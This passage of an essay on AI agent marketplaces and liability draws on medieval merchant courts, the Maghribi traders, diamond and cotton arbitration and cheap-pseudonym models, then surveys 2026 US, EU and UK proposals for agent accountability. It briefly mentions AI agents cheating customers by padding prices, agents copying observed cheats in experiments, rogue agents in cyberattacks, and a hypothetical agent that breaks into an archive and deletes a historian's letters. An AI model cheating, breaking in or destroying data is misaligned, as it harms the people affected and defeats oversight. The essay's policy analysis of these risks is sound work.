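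The claim that merchants everywhere had the same law has weaker support. Kadens points out in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that medieval English texts used the term "law merchant" mostly for special court procedures and contained little about the rules of buying and selling. Even shipping law, a favourite example of universal custom, varied in its details. If a ship sank and the crew saved some of the cargo, one rule in Lübeck gave the shipowner half the freight charge and another gave all of it. The court in Danzig did not follow its own earlier decision.

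Kadens does not deny that merchants governed some of their own affairs. Flemish guilds, for example, told members at English fairs to take their quarrels with one another to an official the guild had elected. But that was the law of one group of townsmen, which is evidence against a single law for all merchants. In an earlier article, *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004), Kadens argued that merchants' customs might not have worked at all without public police power behind them.

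This evidence refutes Benson's version of the history. The model by Milgrom and colleagues holds up better, because its judge does not have to be private. They wrote that the judge might be a local official, and that the Champagne fairs controlled who could enter and jailed cheats. They also thought that states later took over because public enforcement was cheaper, since a court that can seize property spares every merchant the cost of a query before each trade. The model does explain well why a record of unpaid debts is useful when the debtor is out of the court's reach.

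Medieval courts used both pressure on merchants' reputations and the power to compel them. *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (Sachs, 2012) describes this combination in the St. Ives court.

### Letters between Cairo and Sicily

The best-known evidence for enforcement by reputation concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could lie about the sale price. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argues that the traders dealt with this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news by letter, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

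Greif's clearest example is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom traders accused around 1055 of embezzling a merchant's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation. The threat of a boycott was serious partly because traders switched roles. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* explains that the same trader could be the principal in one deal and the agent in the next, so a cheat risked losing his own agents as well as his commissions.

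Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agency agreements. But they accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. Greif responded in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that courts had only a marginal role in these relationships and that the legal cases Edwards and Ogilvie cited were unrepresentative.

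Both sides of the debate over the Maghribi traders accept that a trader's reputation mattered to at least some of the others. They disagree about whether the whole group would boycott a cheat, and about how often merchants went to court. A marketplace operator therefore can't safely assume from the Maghribi letters that a boycott will happen without anyone organising it.

### Diamonds and cotton

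Modern trade associations organise private enforcement. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied New York's diamond dealers in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Members of the Diamond Dealers Club had to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators, and risked a fine or expulsion if they went to court instead. Dealers learned about one another largely through gossip. The club kept a case confidential if the loser paid. If the loser didn't pay, the club posted the member's name and picture in the clubroom and informed diamond exchanges abroad.

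This closely resembles the model, since an unpaid award damages a dealer more than the original dispute does. A dealer who made an honest mistake could pay the award and keep trading.

*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) describes a more formal system. American cotton merchants and mills took disputes to arbitrators who applied detailed written trade rules. An association could expel a trader who ignored an award, and would tell its members.

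Both trades relied on the state. Courts would enforce an unpaid arbitration award in either trade, and cotton traders used quality standards set by the US Department of Agriculture. But the associations settled most disputes themselves, and could do so faster than a court because their arbitrators already knew the trade.

Access to courts does not always help a community that enforces its own rules. Masten and Prufer (2014) argue that communities and courts suit different kinds of transaction, but that courts can weaken a community's own enforcement.

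### The grocer who cheated a little

Reputation works best against large and obvious cheating. *Cheating Pays* (Kadens, 2019) describes Francis Newton, a London grocer who gave short weight for nearly a decade. He did this despite repeat customers, a powerful guild, busy courts and a great deal of gossip, all of which should have kept him honest. Three lawsuits produced testimony from more than 100 people. In 1622 a court fined Newton £1,000 and made him apologise in front of the guild.

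Newton stayed in business in the same place until he died in 1630. Suppliers kept selling him expensive goods, and fathers still sent him their sons as apprentices.

Kadens explains that victims of small cheats may never notice them. Those who do may think they were mistakes, or may prefer to keep a useful supplier. Kadens (2019), in *The Dark Side of Reputation*, adds that gossip is easy to manipulate. A London trader named Skynner stayed in business because people could not agree on whether he was a fraudster.

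AI agents could make small cheats both easier to commit and easier to catch. A seller's agent might add 1% to every price it quotes to customers who never compare prices, and no single customer would lose enough to complain. A marketplace with access to all the quotes could quickly find the pattern, whereas Newton's guild could not weigh every bag of sugar he sold. But the marketplace would have to look for it, and may have little incentive to do so if it earns a commission on the extra 1%.

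### Returning under a new name

These cases suggest five conditions for a group of traders to police itself. Members must keep a stable identity, trade repeatedly and find out who has cheated. They must also lose something if expelled, and the losses from cheating must fall mostly inside the group. Stable identity is the hardest condition for AI agents to meet, since a suspended trader can open a new account.

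In the example with coins, a cheat pays a judgment of 250 because refusing would mean losing trade worth 300. If a new account costs 5 coins, the cheat will refuse to pay any judgment above about 5 and will open a new account instead. A judgment has to be at least 200 coins to deter cheating, so the system fails however good the records are.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a market where anyone can change names for free. Traders meet at random in every round. Two honest traders earn 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. After each round some traders leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names.

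Almost everyone is honest if names are permanent, but if traders can change names freely, trust in newcomers collapses because a cheater could return under a new name and be trusted again. The market can still work if newcomers accept bad treatment at first. In the model, established traders are allowed to cheat newcomers some of the time, which makes an established name worth keeping. If 10% of traders leave after each round, established traders have to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers.

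Honest newcomers pay these dues as well. In a large market with occasional mistakes, Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better. If a share r of traders leaves each round, the average trader loses

r / (2 − r)

of what full cooperation would have paid. With 10% turnover the loss is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5%. With 25% turnover it is about 14%. An agent marketplace where people set up agents for one job and then drop them could have high turnover, so it would be a bad place to rely on dues.

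In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers are usually milder than being cheated. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. An agent marketplace could hold a new seller's payments for longer, though honest new sellers would have to wait too.

An entry fee also discourages name changes, but a fee high enough to stop a rich cheat may keep out a poor but honest trader. A deposit that the trader forfeits for cheating is fairer, because honest traders get it back. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit needs a central authority to decide who has cheated. A marketplace operator can fill that role. In the coin example, the deposit would have to be at least 200 coins, which a small seller might struggle to raise.

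Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each market. Cryptography stops the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. The trader stays anonymous but cannot return under a new pseudonym to escape a bad record. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal, because one person can run any number of copies of an agent. Proposals to register companies run by AI agents have a similar aim but give up the anonymity.

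Identifying the person doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may recruit a friend or form a new company. Medieval authorities could respond to elusive wrongdoers by threatening their whole community. In 1242–3, after Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed merchants in Italy on their way to the fairs, the count of Champagne threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims were compensated. Edwards and Ogilvie cite this as an example of the counts' efforts to protect traders.

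A marketplace could copy the idea by suspending every agent from a provider that refuses to fix a known fault. A provider cannot change its name as easily as a customer can. But the provider's honest customers would lose their agents too, so suspension should be a last resort.

### How agents meet the other conditions

Repeated dealing gives principals a strong reason not to let their agents cheat, at least if the record follows the principal. In the example with coins, raising δ from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the value of future trade from 300 coins to 7,425. A principal whose agents trade all day therefore has much more to lose than a merchant who visited a few fairs a year. A trader might still behave well on small orders and then cheat on one very large one, so a marketplace could limit order sizes according to how much the trader stands to lose.

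Sharing information should also take little effort. A buyer's agent can check a seller's record before every purchase, which few people would bother to do. The marketplace could encourage this as the medieval judge does in the model, by promising a refund only to buyers whose agents checked first. That would be reasonable if the check is free and automatic, but unfair to users who don't know their agent skipped it.

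The information has to be accurate. In 1293 a London merchant's representative sued William Martin at St. Ives for £11, and Martin produced a receipt for the debt. The receipt was almost certainly a forgery, but the court would not let the representative challenge another person's document, and fined him for making a false claim. An agent marketplace needs a way to contest a bad review or a false complaint, especially when software can write thousands of them.

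Agents can also learn to cheat from records, as they did in Vaid's experiments when they copied their teammates' cheats. A marketplace might therefore let agents see that a seller has an unpaid judgment without showing exactly how the seller cheated.

Membership is valuable only if a trader has nowhere equally good to go. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that smaller fairs had trouble competing with Champagne partly because a merchant could cheat somebody at one and return to Champagne with a clean record. They also concede that their model doesn't explain how news of a cheat travelled between trading centres. New agent marketplaces will have the same problem as the small fairs unless they share records of unpaid judgments, as the diamond exchanges did. But if they do share records, one operator's mistake could shut an honest seller out of every market.

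Better records help least with the last condition, that losses stay inside the group. When a diamond dealer cheats another dealer, the victim can complain to the club. In the model, only a merchant who took part in the trade and made the query can complain to the judge. The owner of a website that an agent overloads has done neither, so the agent's record stays clean and its trading partners have no reason to avoid it. A marketplace could accept complaints from outsiders, but its members would then pay to investigate harm that didn't affect them.

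## What must public law supply?

Public law has to protect the people whom contracts cannot cover. They need somebody to sue, and often an investigator with the power to find out who that is. General law already provides some of this protection. Rules written specifically for AI agents provided very little of it as of December 2026, because most were still bills or voluntary guidance.

### What general law already covers

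Someone harmed by an agent can sue without waiting for an AI statute. As Lawfare explains, tort law covers negligent or dangerous activities, and the threat of a costly judgment gives AI developers a reason to take care. Laws against hacking, fraud and price-fixing also apply to people who use agents.

Public authorities can also sue, even when no single victim has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety.

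General law has a gap when an AI agent causes harm and no person or company was obviously careless. Employers are normally liable for torts that their employees commit at work, and some scholars would apply the same rule to people who use AI agents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only if the employee committed a tort. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so the victim must prove that a person or company was at fault. Giving agents legal duties would make the employer rule easier to apply, though a person or company would still have to pay.

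### What lawmakers have proposed

Committees of the US House approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. By 4 December there were three main proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

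| Proposal | Who would check the models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, human oversight, limits on how fast capabilities grow |

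All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. They target developers, so they would do little about an unwanted order for 100 mugs.

The SAFE AI Act matters most to people outside the contract, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Companies would also face civil penalties, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Such penalties normally go to the government, not to victims. Most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed.

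The FRONTIER Act is less useful to an individual victim. Its July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists cyberattacks and theft by an unsupervised model among the dangers it covers. But an agent that wipes one person's files would fall far below the threshold for catastrophic risk in a related June draft, which ArcaMax reports as more than 50 people killed or injured or over $1 billion in property damage.

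Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, deals more directly with agents. It would require covered platforms to admit authorised third-party agents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). His office's summary of the June draft describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, which would have to act in their users' best interests and show websites that they had valid authorisation (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). If the Act covered Amazon, the result would be close to Zhang and Xu's certified delegation.

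Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, partly to deter attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

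The White House and the states have moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releasing models. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the transparency rules in the June federal draft closely follow state laws. Such rules help governments spot danger, but they do not compensate anyone for lost files.

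The EU has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, but has delayed much of it. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Stricter duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. An agent that only shops would not normally count as high-risk. The Product Liability Directive will probably do more than the AI Act for strangers whom an agent injures.

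Official guidance mostly applies existing duties to agents. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, much as they are for employees, even if another company supplied the agent. That helps a customer misled by a shop's agent, but it doesn't settle who pays when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and keep humans accountable.

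### Four ways to divide the work

Some people would leave most of the rules to contracts and let courts fill the gaps. Benson's account of merchant law is the purest version of this view. Krier's plan for agents that bargain with everyone affected is more moderate because it keeps a role for the state. The best argument for this approach is that a bad contract term is easier to correct than a statute based on a wrong guess. Courts also see real disputes before they make a rule. The Ninth Circuit, for instance, could examine how Comet worked before deciding who was entering Amazon's store.

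A reader's comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the terms a bystander would accept depend on who bears the loss when there is no contract, and that only general law can settle this.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, would put a floor of mandatory rules under private contracts. One of its model bills would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful, and would void waivers and forced indemnities. A second bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model and allows courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. A floor is attractive because it lets companies agree on price, quality and which of them finally bears a loss, but stops them from bargaining away a stranger's claim. It is hard to decide how high the floor should be,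 because full liability for every harm would also fall on a developer that had taken every sensible precaution.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a third arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work like this:

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those results.
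3. AI companies must buy regulation from one of the licensed regulators, which compete for their business.
4. The government checks the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails.

The best argument for regulatory markets is that private regulators can hire experts and change their methods faster than a government agency can, while the government keeps control of the goals. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, so the government has to be able to tell when a regulator is failing.

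The independent verification organisations in the federal bills are a weaker version of the same idea. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the June draft would require large developers to hire licensed organisations to assess how they handle catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Secretary could set minimum quality standards. Another way to encourage audits is to offer companies immunity from lawsuits in return, one of the approaches that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes. Immunity might make companies more open about their mistakes, but the victims would bear their own losses.

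The fourth position is that agents need new public infrastructure before any of these systems can work well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that markets of strangers have long relied on legal identity. Ancient Athenians had to be registered as citizens to enforce contracts in court, and modern companies have to register before they can sue, but agents have no equivalent form of legal identity.

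Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make agents accountable. The first is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. Victims would then have someone to sue, but few legal systems hold people liable for conduct they could neither foresee nor control. The second is to give the agent legal personhood, along with assets that a court could seize. Hadfield and Koh don't choose between the two. They also ask how long an agent's record should follow it, since a permanent blacklist might punish an agent forever for one accident.

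Blycha and colleagues propose a more detailed system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. AULA would register each agent to at least one identified legal person and attach machine-readable legal terms to it. Software would check those terms and the applicable law each time the agent acts. A hotel-booking agent might lose its power to book in a country where its owner's licence had expired.

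AULA would still depend heavily on contracts, but a public registry would show whose they are. Blycha and colleagues also argue that strict liability without such infrastructure could discourage people from using agents, because they would have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. AULA remains a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one limit and say it still needs testing with real data.

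### An agent nobody can trace

Suppose an amateur historian keeps 20 years of scanned family letters in an online archive. An agent gets in through a security flaw and deletes them all. Scanning the letters again would cost $20,000. The agent's operator downloaded the model, rented a server under a false name and paid in cryptocurrency, so nobody knows whether the operator ordered the deletion or the agent went wrong.

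| | Who would pay | Who would investigate | What would stop a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and courts | Usually the historian | The archive's host, and perhaps the police | The host fixes the flaw |
| Mandatory floor | The developer, if the law covers the harm | Police, or the historian's lawyers | Developers have a reason to add safeguards |
| Licensed private regulators | Usually the historian, unless licences require a fund | The regulator, but only among its own clients | Stricter rules for those clients |
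| Public registry | The operator, if registered | The registry and the police | Sites refuse unregistered agents |

With contracts alone, the historian's best hope is that the host kept a backup. The host's terms probably cap what it owes. The server company could close the operator's account, but the operator could rent another server the same afternoon.

Of the four, only a mandatory floor might give the historian a defendant who can pay even if nobody finds the operator. The historian would still have to work out which model the agent used. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would not help, because it is limited to catastrophes and the loss of some letters is not one. The SAFE AI Act might help, but only if the deletion was unintended. In the EU, the historian might have a claim under the Product Liability Directive, unless the downloaded model fell under the directive's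 exemption for non-commercial open-source software.

Licensed regulators would help more if every server company had to have one. A regulator could then require those companies to check customers' identities and keep records, which would make the next operator easier to trace. A registry would help if the archive admitted only registered agents, but this agent broke in, and registration can't stop an attack through a flaw that the host hasn't fixed.

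The historian therefore needs an investigator who can order server companies and cryptocurrency exchanges to hand over their records, with help from other countries if necessary. The historian also needs a compensation fund that businesses cannot avoid by changing marketplaces. None of the four arrangements guarantees either. A levy of $1 a year on each of a million registered agents would cover 50 losses of $20,000 a year.

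### Would early rules freeze the market?

The main objection to acting now is that agents are changing too quickly for lawmakers to regulate well. EU lawmakers, for example, originally designed the AI Act for systems with a specific purpose and added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, so it is unclear what the developer of a model has to report. UETA, by contrast, has remained workable through 27 years of new technology because its drafters left many details to the courts.

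Rules can also favour large companies. A $100,000 audit costs $1,000 per customer for a provider with 100 customers, but 10 cents per customer for one with a million. The June federal draft dealt with this by covering only developers with revenue above $500 million. Small operators would be harder to exempt from a registry, because the person who wiped the historian's archive may well be one.

Hadfield and Koh also suggest that governments may need to confine some agents to approved platforms, where regulators can monitor them. That would make the agents easier to control, but it could give the platforms' owners a captive market.

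Contracts can freeze a market as effectively as public law can. Apple's ban on steering customers to cheaper payment options survived for years, and Amazon can refuse every shopping agent except its own. A platform has a financial reason to exclude rivals, which a legislature usually lacks. Public rules can also open a market, as the EU's did for app stores and Warner's bill would for shopping agents.

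Whether that bill helped small providers would depend on how the registry worked. Warner's office wants a process "swift enough to approve innovative user services". If approval took a year, a startup could run out of money waiting, whereas OpenAI could afford the delay. A low fee, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce OpenAI's advantage.
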